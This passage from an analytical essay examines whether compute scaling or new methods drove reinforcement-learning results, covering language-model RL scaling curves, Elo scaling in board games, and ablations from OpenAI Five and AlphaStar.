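Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods on mathematics problems. In their largest test, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. The model's success rate on 1,000 problems held back from training closely followed the prediction. A larger model also stayed close to its curve when they extended its training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

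These runs used far more compute than the game experiments, but the predictions extrapolated only two to three times beyond the data, compared with 100 times in Starpilot and Craftax. Predicting the effect of doubling the compute is also an easy test if the model is already near its ceiling, because its performance can change little. The curves were also fitted without roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where results did not follow the same pattern.

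The ceiling depended on the training method. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Three identical runs suggested an error margin of about 0.02, so this was a real difference. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings. A developer who compared methods after only a short run could therefore pick the one that ends up worse.

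The effect of each choice also depended on the others. When Khatri and colleagues removed the components of their final method one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even removing the more precise calculations made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the alternatives they tested became unstable in longer runs, which a curve fitted to the early stages cannot reliably predict.

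Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested predictions on subjects outside the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and, in a second run, on mathematics and programming. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute.

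Within the first 200 steps, the straight line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off and followed the sigmoid better on several tests. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for programming and planning. A good fit to earlier results therefore did not show which formula would predict later ones, even over a single doubling.

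Cheng and colleagues explain the similarity with a simplified mathematical model in which training makes a language model more likely to choose strategies that work. Under the simplified model's assumptions, both formulas are good approximations over a limited stretch of training, and the error can grow with the square of that stretch's length. This helps explain why simple curves fit so well, but it doesn't justify extending them far.

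The sigmoid and the Elo laws are more alike than they look. An agent whose strength grows as C^α has a win rate against a fixed opponent of

1 / (1 + (C_opponent / C)^α)

which is the sigmoid above with R₀ = 0 and A = 1. A straight line in Elo and an S-shaped curve in win rate can thus describe the same progress. What Khatri and colleagues add is a ceiling below a perfect score, which depends on how the developers train the model.

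### What carries over to Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In self-play, an agent's opponents improve along with it. The board-game agents also learned by playing themselves, and their results still followed a smooth scaling law, so self-play alone does not prevent one. The researchers rated all of these agents after training against a common set of players, so the changing opponents did not affect how playing strength was measured.

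The steepest scaling law in the table, the one for Hex, gives a win rate of only 93% for eight times the compute, compared with the 99.9% that OpenAI reported for the version that beat OG. Playing strength might rise faster with compute in Dota 2 than in Hex, or the other changes to the agent might explain the difference. None of the scaling studies provides a slope for the five-player game that could separate these causes.

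An Elo scaling law has a deeper problem when agents beat each other in a cycle. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another paper and the third scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three have the same Elo rating. Equal ratings imply a 50% chance of winning each match, but the real chance is either 0 or 100%. Jones acknowledges that Elo fails in such cases, as do Neumann and Gros.

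Since cycles were rare among AlphaStar's main agents, a scaling law fitted to their ratings might have worked reasonably well. It would have worked much less well for the exploiters, because more compute could help an exploiter find a weakness in one opponent without raising its rating against the whole league.

Ratings from games among similar agents may also miss weaknesses that none of those agents can exploit. Neumann and Gros checked for this in Connect Four by re-rating their agents using only games against a perfect solver weakened to different degrees. The relation between strength and network size hardly changed. Nobody has a perfect player for Dota 2 or StarCraft II, so the nearest equivalent is a large number of human opponents. When OpenAI let the public play against its agent, 29 teams found ways to beat it, which a rating based on earlier versions of the same agent could not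 have predicted.

A basic test in Dota 2 would have needed little compute compared with the project itself. Training two more agents from scratch, one with a hundredth of Rerun's compute and one with a tenth, would have added about 11% to Rerun's total. Finding the best network size and settings for each budget, as Zheng and colleagues did, would have taken many more runs. But most of those could have been at the smallest budget, where 100 runs would have used as much compute as one Rerun.

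## Did the projects do without new algorithms?

OpenAI Five learned with an existing algorithm, PPO, but its success also depended on engineering and on its designers' knowledge of Dota 2. AlphaStar combined existing methods with new ones, and DeepMind's experiments show that the choice of method greatly affected how skilled an agent became with a fixed amount of experience.

### OpenAI's claim

In June 2018, when its agent had begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning "without fundamental advances", given sufficient scale and "a reasonable way of exploring". After the match against OG, OpenAI said it had expected to need ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an agent sets longer-term goals for another. It concluded instead that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

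Researchers had doubted that existing algorithms could plan that far ahead. Training discounts future rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γ^t of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. A reward loses half its value after

ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps

In the June 2018 run, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. By OpenAI's account, the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second, although another project had used 46 seconds with a different method. OpenAI Five's final settings imply a half-life of almost ten minutes, more than a thousand times the longest in the PPO paper.

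The argument that scale made the difference has four steps:

- OpenAI used an existing algorithm.
- That algorithm could not play Dota 2 well at a small scale.
- It could at a large scale.
- Nothing else that mattered changed.

The win over OG shows that OpenAI Five succeeded at large scale, at least in the restricted version of Dota 2, but the rest of the claim needs a closer look.

### How much of PPO OpenAI kept

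OpenAI kept PPO's core, including its limit on how much an update can change the policy. Early in the project, Berner and colleagues also considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning (the approach behind DQN) and evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and favor those that help. PPO was the first to make progress. Berner and colleagues reported no full-scale runs with the alternatives, so the project shows that PPO was good enough, but not whether another algorithm would have done as well.

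OpenAI Five did not search ahead during play or learn from recordings of human games. Before its games against OG, however, a drafting program chose its heroes using minimax, a classic search method that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. With 17 heroes there are only 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, so OpenAI could estimate the agent's chance of winning for each pair in advance. In the first game, that estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick.

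Data from human games also had a small role. During training, OpenAI varied the heroes' purchases at random, partly by adding items that people usually buy for each hero. Berner and colleagues say no other part of the system relies on such data. Neither exception changed how PPO updated the network, so OpenAI's description of its algorithm is accurate.

### Whether PPO failed at a small scale

The evidence that existing algorithms fail at a small scale is weak. OpenAI chose Dota 2 because the game felt out of reach of those algorithms, but that was an expectation, not an experimental result. In OpenAI's later batch-size test, the baseline used only 64 optimizer GPUs and reached a TrueSkill rating of 175, which is 70 points above the scripted program. OpenAI stopped these runs after about a week, so nobody knows how good the agents would have become.

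"Scale" can also mean either the total amount of training or the number of machines working at once. Judging by the batch-size results, a smaller cluster might have reached the same skill months later.

PPO could also fail with plenty of machines, as it did when the optimizers trained on games that were hours old. Programming errors also affected training. According to OpenAI, the code that beat amateur teams in June 2018 still had serious bugs, including one that heavily penalized the agent for reaching level 25. A disappointing run is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm needs more compute, because the cause may be a fault in the system around it.

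### What OpenAI added besides compute

The largest addition was Rapid, the system that distributed training over thousands of machines. OpenAI said most of its research effort went into achieving and using this scale. Rapid counts as engineering because it ran PPO on more machines without changing the rule for updating the policy.

Surgery, which let OpenAI keep training the same agent through major changes, comes closer to a new method. In August 2018, OpenAI wrote that it usually trained each major revision of its agent from scratch, and it later called continuing through such changes an open challenge in other areas of reinforcement learning. But Rerun became stronger than OpenAI Five without surgery, so surgery wasn't necessary to reach that level of play.

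The rewards contained a lot of knowledge about Dota 2. A win earned 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, and a hero lost 1 point for dying. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because players earn much more late in the game and training would otherwise have neglected the early stages. Berner and colleagues based the rewards on their own familiarity with the game and made only minor changes afterwards.

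OpenAI tested how much these rewards helped in both versions of the game. In the one-on-one game, it used 4,500 CPU cores and 16 GPUs to train a bot whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. This bot learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while partway through training. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players on the scale OpenAI then used, while the best bot with detailed rewards reached 90.

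Berner and colleagues ran a small Dota 2 experiment with rewards based only on winning or losing. They lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour so that the agent could connect its actions with the final result. The agent reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat the scripted program, which surprised the team, but it needed far more play than an agent with the usual rewards. It learned to coordinate fights late in the game but was less effective at the start.

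These experiments partly support OpenAI's claim, since PPO learned a good deal from wins and losses alone. They also suggest how much compute the hand-written rewards saved. If the tenfold slowdown applied to the whole five-player run, OpenAI Five would have needed 7,700 petaflop/s-days instead of 770. Even that might not have been enough, since the one-on-one bot plateaued.

More training could sometimes replace a hand-written reward. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its one-on-one bot creep blocking, in which a hero stands in front of its own side's troops to slow them down. A team member later left a two-on-two agent training while he was on vacation, and when he returned, it had learned creep blocking without any special reward.

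OpenAI relied heavily on varying the training games to encourage exploration. Its first agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but played badly against humans. OpenAI then began randomizing the units' properties, such as health, speed and starting level, and the agent started beating people. Later, when a test player kept defeating the one-on-one bot, OpenAI increased the randomization and the player began to lose.

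Roshan, a powerful monster in Dota 2, is an example of why compute alone might not have been enough. Agents could not defeat Roshan early in training, so they learned to stay away and would not have tried again once they were strong enough. Berner and colleagues set Roshan's health randomly between zero and its normal value, which made the monster easier to kill in some games. Randomizing a simulation is a general technique that OpenAI also used in robotics, but recognizing that it would help with Roshan required knowledge of Dota 2.

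Not all of these measures were necessary. OpenAI also assigned heroes at random to particular lanes, the main paths between the bases, and penalized them for leaving. It later trained agents with and without this rule and found that it made little difference.

Scripted purchases left the agent with fewer decisions to learn. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but an agent given control of a new action could use it badly at first, learn never to use it, and so never discover when it was useful.

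OpenAI beat the world champions with PPO, an existing algorithm, but people had to supply suitable rewards, training games and scripts. The results therefore don't show that scale alone was enough.

### AlphaStar's new methods

Two years before the AlphaStar paper, *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2017) reported that standard deep reinforcement learning agents reached the level of a novice in small practice scenarios but made no significant progress in the full game. These results were initial baselines, so they do not show what the same algorithms could have done with AlphaStar's compute.

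Vinyals and colleagues argue in the AlphaStar paper that self-play with simple exploration cannot realistically discover new strategies in StarCraft II. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units can benefit from aircraft only after it constructs the right buildings, produces the aircraft and learns to control them, which takes thousands of steps. Until it can do all of this well, trying makes it lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units. DeepMind used human games throughout training so that the agents would keep using a wide range of strategies.

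In self-play, an agent can also forget how to beat earlier opponents as it learns to beat its latest one. DeepMind addressed this with league training, in which the main agents play against themselves and against saved copies of all the league's agents. Main exploiters play only against main agents, to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. The main agents then have to learn to defeat the exploiters.

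Between 50% and 65% of the main agents' games in the full league used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which selects difficult opponents more often. The probability that agent A meets opponent B is proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. For example, if an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents, p = 2 gives them 1%, 28% and 71% of the matches, respectively. An opponent that the agent always beats gets none.

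OpenAI Five used an idea similar to PFSP in the 20% of its games against older versions. Each old version had a score that fell when the current agent beat it, and the agent played lower-scoring versions less often. Berner and colleagues treat this as a detail of self-play, whereas Vinyals and colleagues introduce PFSP as a new method. How many new algorithms each project needed therefore depends partly on how the team described its work.

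The upgoing policy update (UPGO), which keeps later mistakes from counting against good decisions, estimates the return from step t (the reward from then on) as

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action was at least as good as expected
Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and V is the value function's estimate of what will follow.

### AlphaStar's skill at equal experience

DeepMind measured how much these methods mattered through ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. The reinforcement-learning ablations were the small runs of 10^10 steps, in which main agents normally split their games equally between self-play and PFSP. The clearest results concern human data.

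| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Starting point, plus a penalty for departing from the imitation-trained policy | 1,400 |
| All of the above, plus information about human strategies | 1,540 |

On the same scale, the game's built-in "very easy" bot is rated 418 and the "elite" bot 603. The agent without human data, rated 149, was therefore still worse than the "very easy" bot after ten billion steps. AlphaStar's Elo formula implies that the agent with full use of human data, rated 1,540, would win 97% of games against the agent without it.

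Ten billion steps of reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation-trained agent. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised the result by another 380 points, and adding human strategies raised it by 140 more. The recordings are data, not an algorithm, but most of the improvement over imitation depended on how DeepMind used them during reinforcement learning.

Other ablations also found large effects. In the table, the network results come from imitation-trained agents, and the rest come from reinforcement learning.

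| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the value function see the opponent's observations | Average win rate against fixed opponents | 22% | 82% |
| Adding several components to a simpler network | Win rate against the "elite" bot | 7% | 87% |
| Replacing half of self-play with PFSP | Elo | 1,519 | 1,540 |
| Replacing half of self-play with PFSP | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training | 46% | 71% |
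| Adding both kinds of exploiters | Main agents' Elo | 1,540 | 1,824 |

DeepMind's changes to the update rule raised the win rate from 49% to 82%, and giving the value function information about the opponent had a larger effect. OpenAI Five's value function did not get this information. Berner and colleagues call the technique promising for Dota 2, so better methods might have reduced the compute OpenAI Five needed.

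Ordinary self-play achieved almost as high an Elo rating as self-play mixed with PFSP. The 21-point difference corresponds to a win rate of only 51%. PFSP mainly helped agents remember how to beat their earlier versions.

### What the exploiters cost

The main agents gained 284 Elo points when DeepMind added exploiters to the league, which implies that they would win about 67% of games against main agents trained without them. But training the exploiters also takes compute. If the experiment used the full league's mix of agents for a single race, it trained three exploiters alongside one main agent. If the limit of 10^10 steps also applied to each agent separately, the league used about four times as much compute as the main agent alone.

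Extra compute might have produced a similar gain without exploiters. According to the scaling laws for other games, four times the compute gives a win rate of about 63% in Oware, 68 to 70% in Connect Four, Pentago, Starpilot and Craftax, and 85% in Hex. Nobody has measured this for StarCraft II, so the exploiters' effect on Elo does not clearly show that method mattered more than compute.

The exploiters' effect on the league as a whole is better evidence for the method. Vinyals and colleagues also compared leagues using each one's least exploitable mixture of agents. A league of main agents alone scored 6% on this measure, and adding exploiters raised the score to as much as 62%. Exploiters search specifically for strategies that beat the main agents, and extra self-play may never find those strategies.

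The results for human data and the value function are easier to interpret, because those changes did not require more agents. With each agent's experience fixed at 10^10 steps, changing the method alone could take an agent from losing to the easiest bot in the table to beating the hardest.

### Later StarCraft II agents

Other teams soon tried to train StarCraft II agents more efficiently. The *‘AlphaStar’ directory*, a reading list on gwern's website, includes two 2020 papers with this aim in their titles, one by Wang and colleagues on an agent called SCC and one by Han and colleagues on TStarBot-X.

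A strong agent trained on a smaller budget would show that AlphaStar used more compute than necessary, but not why less was enough. Later teams could build on DeepMind's published methods and use the same public collection of human games. They did not have to repeat the experiments that led to AlphaStar, just as Rerun used lessons from OpenAI Five.

The agents would also have to pass the same test, because a short series against a few professionals, like the ones AlphaStar's preliminary version won, is not comparable with anonymous games on Battle.net.

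### Compute and exploration

A supporter of OpenAI's view could object that DeepMind stopped its ablations too early. At its average rate, OpenAI Five played ten billion timesteps in about four hours. OpenAI reported that after several hours of training, its heroes were beginning to collect gold systematically and fight over the middle of the map. They took several days to use basic human strategies consistently. The AlphaStar agent trained without human data may have been at a similarly early stage, and might have improved greatly with a hundred or a thousand times as much play.

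But more play helps only if the agent keeps trying promising strategies. In Vinyals and colleagues' aircraft example, the agent has no reason to do so, and OpenAI's agents had the same difficulty with Roshan. OpenAI got around this by changing the training games and DeepMind by using human strategies, so neither team relied only on self-play and a reward for winning.

The two teams also left different parts of their games to training. OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units, because supporting them would have added technical complexity. AlphaStar had to command any combination of its units. Comparing the projects, Vinyals and colleagues also point to OpenAI Five's simplified rules, limited choice of heroes and hand-coded subsystems. PPO's success in Dota 2 is therefore weak evidence that it would have mastered StarCraft II with the same compute.

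A laboratory can still have good reasons to try more compute before looking for a new algorithm. Extra machines make almost any experiment faster, whereas years of research on hierarchical reinforcement learning might produce nothing useful. OpenAI could not have known that PPO would be good enough for Dota 2 without training it at large scale. The risk is that a method stops improving well short of the goal, as happened in some of the language-model experiments, where the training method affected the best performance a model could reach.

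Two further runs would have tested the claim about scale more directly. OpenAI could have trained a full-size agent with rewards only for winning and without randomized games, and DeepMind could have trained a full league without human data. Neither team reported doing so.
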